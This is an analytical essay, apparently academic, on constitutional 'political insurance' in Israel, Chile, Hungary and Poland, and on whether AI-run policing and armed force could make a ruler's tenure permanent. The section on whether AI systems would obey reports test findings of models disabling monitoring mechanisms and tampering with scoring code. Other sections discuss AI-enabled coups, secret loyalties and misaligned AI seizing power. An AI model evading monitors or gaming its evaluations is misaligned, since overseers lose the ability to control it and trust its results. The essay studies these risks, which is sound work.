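Ginsburg interprets Israel's 1992 Basic Laws as insurance for a secular elite, while Hirschl argues that the same elite was preserving its dominance. Parliament passed the laws in March, three months before an election that the governing Likud party lost. Their sponsors were secular politicians from several parties, including Likud's justice minister, Dan Meridor, which fits Hirschl's account of a social elite better than an explanation based on one party's fear of defeat. But religious parties bargained over the text as well as resisting it. The drafters left out equality, free expression and freedom of religion, and protected existing laws from challenge under the law on human dignity.

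The selection of judges fits both Ginsburg's theory and Hirschl's. A nine-member committee appointed them, and its three Supreme Court justices and two bar association representatives together had a majority. That majority prevented any party from packing the court, as Ginsburg's theory requires, and let lawyers and sitting judges keep choosing people like themselves, as Hirschl's requires.

The court's rulings only partly fit Hirschl's account. In 2012 it struck down the law that exempted ultra-Orthodox students from military service, as he would predict. But in 2005 it ordered better compensation for settlers whom the government was removing from Gaza, few of whom belonged to the secular elite. The secular side also weakened its own protection to gain ultra-Orthodox support. After the court signalled in 1993 that a ban on importing non-kosher meat would breach the Basic Law on freedom of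 occupation, a Labor-led government had parliament add a clause allowing 61 of the 120 members to override that law.

Both accounts also assume that the legislators knew what they were creating. Only 32 members voted for the law on human dignity, with 21 against, and neither law gave judges explicit power to annul legislation. The Supreme Court claimed that power in 1995, and some legislators protested that they had never meant to grant it. Records of what the sponsors told their colleagues in 1992 would therefore be better evidence than anything the court did later. Later events do support one part of Hirschl's argument, that groups shut out by an elite will see the court as the elite's property. In March 2025 a coalition that included ultra-Orthodox parties voted to remove the bar association's representatives from the committee, starting with the next parliament.

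Indonesia is easier to classify. Dramanda tested both theories on its Constitutional Court and found Hirschl's insufficient, because the push for the court came from politicians who had just gained power through elections rather than from an old elite that was losing it. The split in the power to choose judges also fits insurance better, and Dramanda attributes it more to bargaining than to a commitment to independence. His broader version of the insurance theory, which covers any party in an uncertain transition, fits Indonesia but is harder to disprove, because almost every party in a transition is uncertain about something.

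### Chile's protected minority

Chile's 1980 constitution shows how long protection built for one side can last. Pinochet's military government wrote it, and it gave him eight more years in power, followed by a plebiscite on another eight. He lost the plebiscite in October 1988 with 44 per cent of the vote, and his government then had seventeen months to prepare to leave office. In 1989 it agreed with the opposition on a package of amendments. One of them raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38, which diluted the influence of the nine appointed senators.

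The appointed senators still decided who controlled the chamber. In the December 1989 election, the centre-left coalition won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the right's 16 senators and the nine appointees together outnumbered it by 25 to 22. The two-member districts also helped the right. In western Santiago, the future president Ricardo Lagos won 31 per cent of the vote but lost to Jaime Guzmán, who had helped write the constitution and won 17 per cent, because the centre-left list's total of about 62 per cent was just short of double the right's share. Changing the laws on education or the armed forces required four-sevenths of each chamber, or 27 of the 47 senators, so the coalition needed votes from the right or the appointees.

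Other arrangements protected individuals. A 1978 amnesty covered most of the killings of the regime's first years. The outgoing government paid elderly Supreme Court justices to retire so it could appoint younger ones. Elected presidents could not dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and Pinochet commanded the army until 1998, when he became a senator for life with immunity from prosecution.

| Protection | What it mainly protected | How it ended |
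|---|---|---|
| Appointed and lifetime senators | Policy and power, and Pinochet's immunity | Congress abolished the seats in 2005 |
| Military chiefs whom the president could not dismiss | The army and its officers | Congress restored the president's power in 2005 |
| Two-member districts | Power | Congress replaced them in 2015, and the 2017 election used larger districts |
| Four-sevenths rule for important laws | Policy | Congress lowered it to a majority of members in 2023 |
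| The 1978 amnesty | Persons | Judges narrowed it from the late 1990s |

Chile's elected governments dismantled these protections by amending the constitution and the electoral law, for which they usually needed some votes from the right. By 2005 the right had less reason to defend the appointed senators, because elected presidents could choose some of them and former centre-left presidents had begun to qualify for lifetime seats. The next group would probably have favoured the centre-left. The protection for persons failed earlier, in 2000, when the Supreme Court removed Pinochet's immunity. Elected governments had appointed much of the court by then. Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction. Voters rejected two proposed replacements for the constitution, in 2022 and 2023, so the heavily amended text remains in force.

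The electoral rule lasted because it suited a side that expected to finish second. The government settled the districts after the 1988 plebiscite, when it knew its supporters were a large minority. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary, designed its electoral system expecting to finish first.

### What Fidesz left in place

Fidesz won two-thirds of parliament in 2010 and rewrote the constitution alone. In 2011 Orbán told an Austrian newspaper that he wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments on economic policy. Leaders at the height of their power rarely state this motive so openly. His statement fits the calculation above, in which loyal protection is worth having even when defeat is unlikely. But loyal officials also helped Fidesz govern, so the motive behind any one appointment is uncertain.

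Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, describes how Fidesz gave its allies terms of office longer than the four years between elections. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025 and, by her account, never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. He then became president of the Constitutional Court. Fidesz also expanded the list of "cardinal" laws, which parliament could change only with a two-thirds vote.

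| Office | When the term was due to end | What the new government did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President Tamás Sulyok | 2029 | Ended his term by constitutional amendment |
| Constitutional Court president Péter Polt | 2037 | Removed him through an age limit of 70 |
| Other Constitutional Court judges | After the 2030 election for most | Removed three more through the age limit |
| Supreme Court president Zsolt András Varga | 2030 | Let judges initiate his removal |
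| Fiscal Council's three members | 2029, 2031 and 2034 | Abolished the council's veto over the budget |

The Fiscal Council could have brought down a government. Parliament could not pass a budget without the council's consent, and the president could dissolve parliament if there was no budget by 31 March. Two of the council's three members could therefore have withheld consent shortly before the deadline, allowing a friendly president to call an election when Fidesz was ready for one. This arrangement protected the party's chance of returning to power and did not hinder Fidesz while its allies sat on the council.

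On 12 April 2026 Fidesz lost to Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Tisza won 70 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote, while Fidesz won 26 per cent of the seats with 38 per cent of the vote (Sadurski 2026, *Special Feature*). Four years earlier, almost the same split in Fidesz's favour had given it a two-thirds majority. The electoral system that had kept Fidesz secure now gave its rival enough seats to amend the constitution. Under Chile's rule, a party with 38 per cent of the vote would usually have won enough seats to block amendments.

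Before the main reform passed, Scheppele expected the president and the Constitutional Court to obstruct it. But Fidesz had itself amended the constitution in 2013 to stop the court from reviewing the substance of amendments. Parliament passed the seventeenth amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. President Sulyok protested that it violated the rule of law, but The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he felt legally bound to sign it. He left office that month, about three months after the election.

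His successor, András Baka, had lost his post as head of the Supreme Court when Orbán's government cut his term short in 2011. According to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), the amendment also ended the two-thirds requirement for laws on public finances, state assets and farmland transactions, and the prosecutor general resigned after repeated demands from Magyar. Further changes may follow, because the government plans a new constitution.

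Some of the protection has survived. Népszava's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság tagjait* explains that Parliament elected five new constitutional judges on 15 September, four to replace judges who had reached the age limit and one for a seat whose term ended in November. The other ten of the fifteen judges date from the Fidesz years, and Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes de la Corte* (2026) reports that five of them will reach 70 by 2028. Judges chosen by Fidesz may therefore keep a majority for much of Magyar's first term, though he can amend the constitution if they obstruct him.

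Tisza also accepted some limits on itself, which the insurance theory does not predict for such a dominant party. It restored the court's power to review budget and tax laws, which Fidesz had restricted in 2010, and let the judges choose their own president again. Tisza had 68 per cent support in a July poll, so fear of defeat was probably not the reason. But the government had promised voters to restore the rule of law, and it wanted the European Union to release €16.4 billion in frozen funds, which depended partly on judicial reforms.

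### Poland's disputed judges

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) lost power in October 2023, but its allies kept more of their influence than Orbán's did. The dispute over Poland's Constitutional Tribunal goes back to an earlier majority's attempt to insure itself with loyal judges. Shortly before PiS won the 2015 election, the outgoing centrist majority elected five judges to the fifteen-member tribunal, although two of the seats would become vacant only after the new parliament had met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, refused to swear in any of the five, and the new majority chose five others. The tribunal held that three of the original elections were valid, but PiS kept its own judges. The outgoing majority's attempt to fill the two extra seats had given PiS an excuse to reject all five judges.

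By 2023 PiS had chosen the whole tribunal, whose judges serve nine years. It had also given parliament control over most appointments to the council that selects ordinary judges, and nobody could dismiss the national prosecutor without the president's consent. Donald Tusk's new coalition had 248 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, which was enough to govern but short of the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto. President Duda stayed in office until August 2025, and the PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, narrowly won the election to succeed him.

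The coalition lacked the votes for Hungary's solution, so it looked for ways around the officials it had inherited. In December 2023 its culture minister used company law to replace the managers of public television. In January 2024 the justice minister declared that the national prosecutor had never validly returned from retirement and could therefore be replaced without the president's consent. The government also stopped publishing the tribunal's judgments. These steps reduced the influence of PiS's appointees, but they left Poland with rival claims about who held office and which rulings were valid. Scheppele judges that the coalition had made only modest gains after nearly three years.

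The coalition then tried to change the tribunal by filling vacancies. By October 2026 the current Sejm had elected eight judges, five of whom were still in dispute, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Oświadczenie ośmiorga sędziów TK pod lupą rzecznika dyscyplinarnego* (2026). Nawrocki had accepted oaths from the other three. The disputed five took their oaths in the Sejm without him. Four of them did so in April, and the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, then refused to let them hear cases. UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki* adds that the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, told Nawrocki to accept the oaths urgently. It also said that if he refused, judges could take the oath in his absence, provided that they followed the legal form. Nawrocki replied that Poland's constitution does not mention foreign commissions.

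On 30 October a group of the elected judges entered the tribunal amid protests and riots. Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, reports that one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, gave Święczkowski and his deputy 30-day suspensions for obstructing the tribunal's work. At the start of November, three years after PiS lost its majority, the two sides still disagreed about who could lawfully sit on the tribunal.

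PiS may not have taken over the tribunal as insurance. It did so immediately after winning in 2015, when it wanted to pass its programme without interference. Loyal judges can protect a party after defeat even if it appointed them for another reason, so their usefulness in 2026 is weak evidence of PiS's motives in 2015. The protection lasted for different lengths of time in Poland and Hungary, mainly because the successor governments had majorities of different sizes.

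### When protection is justified

Defenders of political insurance argue that rulers will give up power more willingly if they expect to be safe afterwards. Orbán conceded quickly and moved out of his office on schedule. Pinochet's government also handed over power after losing the 1988 plebiscite, but only once the other junta members had refused him emergency powers on the night of the vote. Their protections made defeat easier to accept, though nobody can show that they would otherwise have resisted it. Bolivia's opposition had less protection, because the judges who were supposed to enforce its bargain helped the governing party undo it.

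The case against loyal institutions is that they shield wrongdoing and let a minority govern from opposition. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, says Orbán's appointees served his rule and then obstructed his successors. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) objects that winning an election does not entitle a new majority to hollow out institutions that protect self-government. This objection is strongest if those institutions would also have restrained the party that staffed them, but Scheppele finds that Fidesz's appointees never restrained Fidesz while it governed.

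An amnesty denies a general's victims justice, but it may be justified if he would otherwise keep power by force. A budget veto that lets a defeated party bring down its successor is much harder to justify. Former rulers have a good claim to a fair trial and a fair chance to win the next election, and neutral courts and electoral bodies can provide both.

Parts of Hungary's reform threaten that fair chance. The new age limit for constitutional judges restores an earlier rule and will also apply to Tisza's appointees. But Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compares it to Fidesz's use of retirement ages to force out judges, and criticises the removals for lacking due process. The new limits on politicians are more worrying. Parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and members of parliament to twelve, counting earlier service. The first limit bars Orbán from returning as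 prime minister. *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), published in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper sympathetic to Fidesz, calculates that the second will bar half of the current opposition members from standing at the next election and nobody from Tisza.

Supporters of the reform reply that sixteen years of entrenchment justified fast action. But another party may win two-thirds of the seats with little more than half the vote, and it could use the same methods against Tisza. Scheppele cites a study which found that, over the past thirty years, 90 per cent of democracies that recovered from autocratic rule slid back within five years. The Venice Commission's experts visited Budapest in late October to examine the amendment, and their non-binding opinion is expected in December.

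In November Fidesz announced that it would challenge the twelve-year limit at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, according to Origo's *A Fidesz a strasbourgi Emberi Jogi Bírósághoz fordult a parlamenti képviselők mandátumának* (2026). In 2016 the same court ruled against Hungary over Baka's removal under Orbán. No Hungarian government can pack that court, so it is still available to Fidesz now that many of the party's appointees have gone.

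## Whether AI-run enforcement could make a ruler's tenure permanent

Orbán's allies held the presidency, the prosecution service and the Constitutional Court, yet he left office on schedule after losing an election. A ruler who wanted to stay after such a defeat would need police, officials and soldiers willing to help. Under AI-run enforcement, AI systems would handle policing, surveillance, administration and armed force without human cooperation. No country has this today. If it became possible, it might give a ruler guaranteed tenure, meaning a zero or near-zero chance of losing power.

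### How rulers lose power

Elected leaders mostly leave through elections and term limits, even those who weaken democracy. Corrales and Stokes (2026), in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, found that most such presidents and prime ministers step down, usually because they lose or cannot stand again. Their figures, reported in the Progress Network's *Aspiring Authoritarians Are Often Beaten*, cover 27 episodes in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 episodes, the leader left without completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Only Nicaragua and Venezuela became fully autocratic.

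Autocrats also have as much to fear from rival autocrats as from democrats. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded whether each autocratic regime that collapsed between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people, fell to a coup, an uprising or an election defeat. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. How leaders lose office also affects what happens to them afterwards. About 8 per cent of those who lost office by regular means suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 per cent of those who lost it irregularly.

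One threat to a ruler often sets off another. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean argue that protest threatens leaders directly, because governing is harder when citizens stop complying, and indirectly, because the ruler's partners become more likely to desert. They expect mass nonviolent protest to be more dangerous to a leader than violent dissent. Several threats combined to bring down Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. After a disputed election, his defence minister and a senior general rebelled, crowds surrounded their camps to protect them, and troops sent against the rebels refused to attack.

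| How rulers lose power | What AI-run enforcement would have to do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Bar rivals, falsify the count or enforce the ruler's refusal to leave | Defeat, if the systems obey the law rather than the ruler |
| Coup | Detect plots and control all the important weapons | A plot by someone who can change the systems' orders |
| Mass revolt | Find organisers early and disperse crowds without human police | Strikes, while the economy still needs workers |
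| Refusal by officials and soldiers | Replace them, including those who supervise and repair the machines | Disobedience or malfunction by the AI systems |
| Foreign defeat | Match or deter the strongest hostile state | Attack by a rival that pulls ahead |
| Death and succession | Enforce the ruler's choice of heir or policies | The ruler's own death |

Coups and revolts seldom succeed unless some of the armed forces refuse to defend the ruler, so refusal is the most important of the three threats. A ruler who no longer needed human soldiers would be safer from all of them.

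### The argument for permanence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) starts from the ways states depend on people. Citizens pay taxes, staff the administration and serve in the army, and even a totalitarian state needs people in its security forces. This dependence limits what a government can do. If it treats the security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, they may overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers can also refuse orders.

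AI could weaken these limits at the same time. If AI systems produced most of the country's output, the government could tax that output and would depend less on its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs less from its taxpayers. Automated police and military units would replace officers who might refuse orders, and better surveillance could let the government stop a protest before it grew large enough to threaten its rule.

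The comparison also shows that money alone does not keep a ruler in power. The Shah of Iran had ample oil revenue, but he fled in January 1979 after a year of protests and strikes, and the following month his generals declared the army neutral. Oil had made him less dependent on taxpayers, but he still needed soldiers and oil workers. An AI-run state would be more secure than his only if it replaced those soldiers and workers too.

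Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, focus on how power is seized. A coup normally requires many people to take part or stand aside, and they argue that AI could let a small group do without them. A head of state might deploy military systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty that others fail to detect. A few people might also have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The same capabilities could help a sitting ruler stay in power.

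An earlier essay, *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the argument beyond a human lifetime. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Human institutions drift because their members die and the next generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. The operators of an AI system can copy it exactly, store a detailed record of its goals in many places, and repair any copy that changes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years if no outside power is strong enough to stop them.

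AI-run enforcement might preserve a ruler's regime after his death, but that would not extend his own time in office. In 1969 Francisco Franco named Juan Carlos as his successor, expecting him to continue the regime. Franco died in November 1975, and Spain held free elections in June 1977 with the new king's support. AI systems instructed to preserve Franco's constitution might have refused to carry out the king's reforms. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about whether a set of goals can last, which is only part of what a ruler wants if he also cares about staying alive and in charge.

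These works describe what could happen if AI became capable enough, but none of them shows that it will. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats AI concentrating the economy and breaking democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very serious.

### What facial recognition did to protest in China

The best-measured evidence concerns facial recognition, a much simpler technology than AI-run enforcement. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined government purchasing records with a database of local unrest to study how Chinese police bought and used facial recognition from the early 2010s onwards. When unrest broke out in a prefecture (an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings), the police there bought more facial recognition in the following quarter, along with more high-resolution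 cameras.

Places with more unrest buy more police AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues predicted each place's unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China. Conditions such as thunder or rain affect whether people join in when protests are happening elsewhere. They then tested whether weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already acquired more AI.

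Unrest rose less with weather-related risk where the police had more AI. With an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in risk went with a rise of about 0.92 standard deviations in unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise in unrest was about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. The result was significant at the 5 per cent level in two of four versions of the analysis and only at the 10 per cent level in the others. AI bought by other government bodies showed no such relationship, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run local governments.

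Cameras appeared to strengthen AI's effect. Beraja and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation increase in a combined measure of cameras and AI halved the weather's effect on unrest, though their printed coefficients imply a cut of about 62 per cent. But in quarters with average weather, places that scored higher on this measure had somewhat more unrest. They had less unrest only when the weather was at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than usual. This suggests that the technology reduced surges of protest without making these places calmer in general.

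Police departments still needed people after they bought AI. They hired fewer officers in the following year, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks, where they could analyse what the systems found. A ruler in this position depends on fewer patrol officers but still needs the analysts.

Local protests also fall far short of threatening the national leadership. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)". In November 2022, extensive surveillance did not prevent crowds from demonstrating against Covid restrictions in several Chinese cities at once. The government stayed in power, but it dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The economic cost of the policy and the spread of a more infectious variant also pushed it to change course.

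### Whether the systems would obey

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI trades the risk that soldiers will refuse orders for the risk that the AI will do something other than what it was ordered to do. AI models have behaved this way in tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) that some leading models tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism that stood in the way of a goal they had been given. METR, a research organisation which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some models had tampered with the code that scored their work instead of doing the task properly. The models' answers to questions suggested that they could recognise that the user did not want this.

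Cheating on a test is different from turning against an owner, and later systems may be more reliable. The findings still matter for a ruler because he would also have to give his systems goals and measure how well they met them. A system told to reduce recorded unrest, for example, might alter the records.

Failures may also be more closely linked among AI systems than among people. Suppose a ruler has 100 army units, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing an order. The chance that more than half will refuse together is extremely small. If the same AI model runs all 100, a fault with a 1 per cent chance of appearing could disable every unit. Real soldiers watch one another and can desert together, so the difference is smaller than this example suggests. Developers can also test an AI system thousands of times, which nobody can do with an army. But the tests are useful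 only if the system behaves the same way in a real revolution, which a ruler cannot check in advance.

Using several different models would reduce the danger of a shared fault, but the models might respond differently to the same order. If one system classified an order to fire on a crowd as illegal and another did not, the ruler would again be waiting to see which units obeyed. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups. A ruler could govern through such systems while he obeyed the law, but could not count on them to keep him in office after he lost an election.

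### Who controls the controllers

Somebody must be able to give AI enforcement systems orders, update them and shut them down if they malfunction. Anyone with that power could use it against the ruler. A traditional plotter has to win over commanders and hope that none of them informs on him, but if a single set of credentials controlled the army, a plotter would need only those credentials. Automation could make coups rarer while also greatly reducing the number of people needed to carry one out.

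The secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe create the same problem. A ruler who buys his enforcement systems from a company has to trust that none of its engineers has secretly built them to obey someone else. He could have other engineers inspect the systems, but then he would have to trust the inspectors. He could also require several people to approve important orders, but any of them could then refuse, which would restore the human veto he had tried to remove.

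A comment on the forum LessWrong, replying to *AI-enabled coups*, adds that a person who attempts such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its owners did not intend, to take power for itself. The plotter has to trust the systems with enough power to win and cannot easily use people to keep them in check. The comment also points out that if the systems seized a country and handed power to the plotter as instructed, this would be a sign that they were obedient. That is reasonable evidence about how they handled their orders so far, but weaker evidence about how later versions would behave or what they would do if the ruler and his heir gave conflicting orders.

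A ruler might keep his office but lose control of policy. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain existing law, until the important decisions no longer depend on citizens or politicians. The ruler would then have permanent tenure but lack much of what makes rulers want to stay, and he might not notice the change.

### Rivals, chips and electricity

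Strong control at home does not protect a ruler from other states. Saddam Hussein of Iraq survived uprisings in 1991 and several plots, but an American-led invasion removed him in 2003. AI might widen the gaps in military power between states, which would make a ruler safer if his systems were better than his enemies' but could put him in greater danger than today if they were worse.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to push each of them to adopt AI for defence and administration. That makes AI-run enforcement more likely, but it also makes it harder for any one ruler to stay ahead of other states. The technology also spreads through trade. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. *AGI and Lock-in* deals with this problem by assuming that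 most of the world's economic and military powers support the lasting institution, or that none can challenge it. A ruler of a single country with armed rivals abroad meets neither condition.

AI systems also need equipment that few countries can make. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A ruler without his own supply could keep using the chips he already had, so an embargo would weaken him gradually. An attack on power stations or data centres could weaken him much faster. He might store spare chips and spread his computers over many sites, but he would still need people to run the power grid and repair the equipment unless robots could do that work.

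Opponents are also unlikely to wait until all this is finished. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing changes that reinforce one another while ignoring those that would slow them down. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrived. Soldiers who learned that machines would soon replace them might have a reason to act while they still held the weapons.

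Jedlička uses historical examples as guides to recurring patterns, but they cannot show that such resistance would succeed. He also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms that will shape the future, and lock-in could help a ruler if each step towards automation seemed too small to fight over. His criticism is strongest during the transition, when the ruler still depends on the people he is replacing, and weaker once the system works without them.

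### Much longer tenure and guaranteed tenure

Closing some of the routes by which rulers lose power could greatly lengthen a ruler's tenure, but the ruler could still lose power by the others. In an invented example, a ruler has a 10 per cent risk of losing power each year, made up of 4 percentage points from elections, 2.5 from coups, 1.5 from revolts (including refusals by soldiers), 0.5 from foreign defeat and 1.5 from death or illness. The example assumes that these risks stay the same from year to year.

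| Situation | Annual risk | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 50 years | Average tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-run enforcement | 10% | 65% | over 99% | 10 years |
| AI closes off elections, coups and revolts | 2% | 18% | 64% | 50 years |
| The same, with a 1-point risk from the AI systems | 3% | 26% | 78% | 33 years |
| A party with the 2% risk that also survives its leaders' deaths | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 200 years |
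| Almost every route closed | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 1,000 years |

Even if AI prevented all elections, coups and revolts from removing a ruler, the ruler would still have almost a one-in-five chance of losing power within ten years. The risk of death also rises with age, so an individual could not expect to rule for the 50-year average in the table. A party could last much longer because it can replace its leaders, but each succession would give internal rivals a chance to fight for control of the AI systems.

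The arguments for permanence therefore make a stronger case that AI could lengthen a ruler's tenure than that it could guarantee it. A ruler could gain decades from systems that are merely better than human police at finding plotters. A guarantee would require lasting obedience from the systems, lasting secure control over them, a lasting supply of chips and electricity, and no foreign rival ever able to win a war. Without that guarantee, a ruler might still find some political insurance worth having.

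A ruler would also find it hard to tell which kind of tenure he had. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, he would have a 95 per cent chance of keeping power for 50 years. At 2 per cent, he would still have a 36 per cent chance. Fifty years in power would therefore be only modest evidence that the risk had almost disappeared, and could not show that it was zero.

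## Whether permanent tenure would end the insurance motive

A ruler who cannot lose office (*p* = 0) never meets the condition for accepting a court, *pqL* > (1 − *p*)*c*, whatever the severity of loss (*L*), the coverage (*q*) or the cost of constraint (*c*). Risk aversion does not change this, because the ruler faces no risk of losing office. This conclusion follows from theory rather than evidence, since no ruler has ever had truly guaranteed tenure.

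It also applies only to the insurance motive. A permanent ruler might still want courts that settle commercial disputes, reassure investors or report on corrupt officials. But he could confine judges to those jobs and keep them away from anything that mattered to him politically.

### When the chance of losing is very small

AI-run enforcement is more likely to leave a ruler with a small risk of losing office than with none, so small risks matter more here than zero risk. Suppose the ruler has a 1 per cent chance of losing office, and the court still covers half the loss and costs 20. He will accept it only if *L* is greater than 3,960, about 40 times the 100 in the original illustration. The odds are 99 to 1 that he stays, so the court has to save him more than 99 times as much if he falls as it costs him if he stays. In the original illustration, risk aversion of the kind used earlier lowers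 the chance of losing office needed for him to accept the court to about 13 per cent, still far above 1 per cent.

Looking further ahead does not by itself revive the motive, because it raises both the ruler's chance of falling and the number of years the court constrains him. A ruler with a 2 per cent risk each year has a 64 per cent chance of falling within fifty years, well above the 29 per cent threshold. But if the 20 he loses by accepting the court covers a four-year term, he loses 5 a year for as long as he governs, and he benefits from the court only once, when he falls.

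| Annual risk of losing power | Average tenure | Total cost of constraint over that tenure | Loss needed to justify the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 50 | 100 |
| 2% | 50 years | 250 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Giving less weight to distant years would not change the last column, because it reduces the total cost and the expected benefit in the same proportion.

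Protections that limit a ruler only a little stay attractive for much longer. An amnesty that lowers his payoff by 1 and covers half his loss is worth having at a 1 per cent risk if *L* is above 198. For a loyal court that lowers his payoff by 1 and covers 80 per cent, the threshold is about 124. A ruler who was becoming safer would therefore probably lose interest in neutral judges long before he lost interest in an amnesty or a loyal court.

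### Whether any loss could be severe enough

Rulers do not seem to regard their own deaths as infinitely bad. If they did, they would accept any limit on their power at any risk of death above zero. Four-fifths of the autocratic leaders who lost office irregularly suffered exile, prison or death, yet people still launch coups to get these posts. They may underestimate the danger, or fear for their families more than for themselves, but their behaviour suggests that they consider power worth a considerable risk of death. A loss could be forty times worse for a ruler than an ordinary defeat, but that is a strong assumption.

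The court would also have to prevent that loss, which is doubtful. Cook and Graham observe that standard insurance theory covers goods that a market can value, and that irreplaceable goods need a separate theory. No payment can restore a dead ruler, so a court helps him only if it prevents the killing. Epperly found that former leaders were more likely to go unpunished where courts were independent, but that finding covers punishment in general, so it does not show that courts prevent killings. If a court prevented only a tenth of the loss, *L* would have to exceed 19,800 at a 1 per cent risk.

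Coverage would probably fall as tenure became more secure, because AI-run enforcement would mainly remove dangers such as election defeat and leave others such as invasion. Judges can protect a president who has lost an election but can do little for one captured by a foreign army. This is an inference, but it fits Epperly and Zeng's view that law is a weak defence against illegal attacks. *p* and *q* would then shrink together, and the motive would fade faster than the 3,960 figure implies.

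### Permanence as a substitute for insurance

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways people guard against a danger besides buying insurance. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, as a sprinkler does in a fire, while self-protection reduces the chance of a loss, as safe wiring does. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the distinction to countries, which often have no market insurer.

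Nobody in this literature discusses a ruler's tenure, but the distinction between self-insurance and self-protection applies to it easily. An independent court is self-insurance because it makes defeat less damaging. Rigging elections, jailing rivals and building AI-run enforcement are self-protection because they make defeat less likely, and guaranteed tenure is the extreme case. A ruler choosing between the two will compare the risks he would still face under each.

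At even odds of losing office, the incumbent in the illustration expects to lose 50 without a court and 35 with one. Guaranteed tenure would reduce his expected loss to zero, so he would prefer it to the court if securing it meant giving up less than 35. He does not need a complete guarantee to prefer this route. The table shows his expected loss at lower levels of risk and the most he would give up to reach each level.

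| Chance of losing after buying enforcement | Expected burden without a court | Expected burden with a court | Most he would pay for the enforcement | Would he still want the court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 35 | No |
| 1% | 1 | 20.3 | 34 | No |
| 10% | 10 | 23 | 25 | No |
| 20% | 20 | 26 | 15 | No |
| 40% | 40 | 32 | 3 | Yes |

An incumbent who could cut his risk of losing office from 50 to 20 per cent for less than 15 would therefore do so and abandon the court. Technology could end his demand for insurance even if it fell far short of making his rule permanent.

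Ehrlich and Becker also showed that insurance and self-protection can sometimes encourage each other. If an insurer charges less to customers with safe wiring, people who buy insurance have a reason to fix their wiring. By contrast, the expected burden of a court grows as a ruler becomes safer, because he is more likely to be in office to bear it. That burden, (1 − *p*)*c*, is 10 at even odds of losing office and 19.8 at a 1 per cent risk. A safer ruler also benefits less from the court, so permanence and political insurance should be substitutes. Ehrlich and Yin (2012) similarly argue in *The Problem of the Uninsured* that fully understanding why people go without health insurance requires considering their other ways of protecting themselves.

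Besides paying for the machines, a ruler who seeks permanent tenure might have to depend on engineers he does not trust, endure foreign sanctions and accept some risk that the systems will not follow his orders. He may also make losing office more dangerous for himself. If he cancels elections and his risk of losing office drops from 50 to 10 per cent, but the loss he faces rises from 100 to 500 because of what he has done, his expected loss is still 50. A court that covered half the loss would reduce his expected loss by 25, which is more than the 18 he would give up to have it, so he would want one again. If it covered only a fifth, the reduction would be 10 and he would refuse. A larger loss can therefore restore the motive for insurance, provided that judges could still protect someone who had ruled in this way.

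### Rivals inside a secure regime

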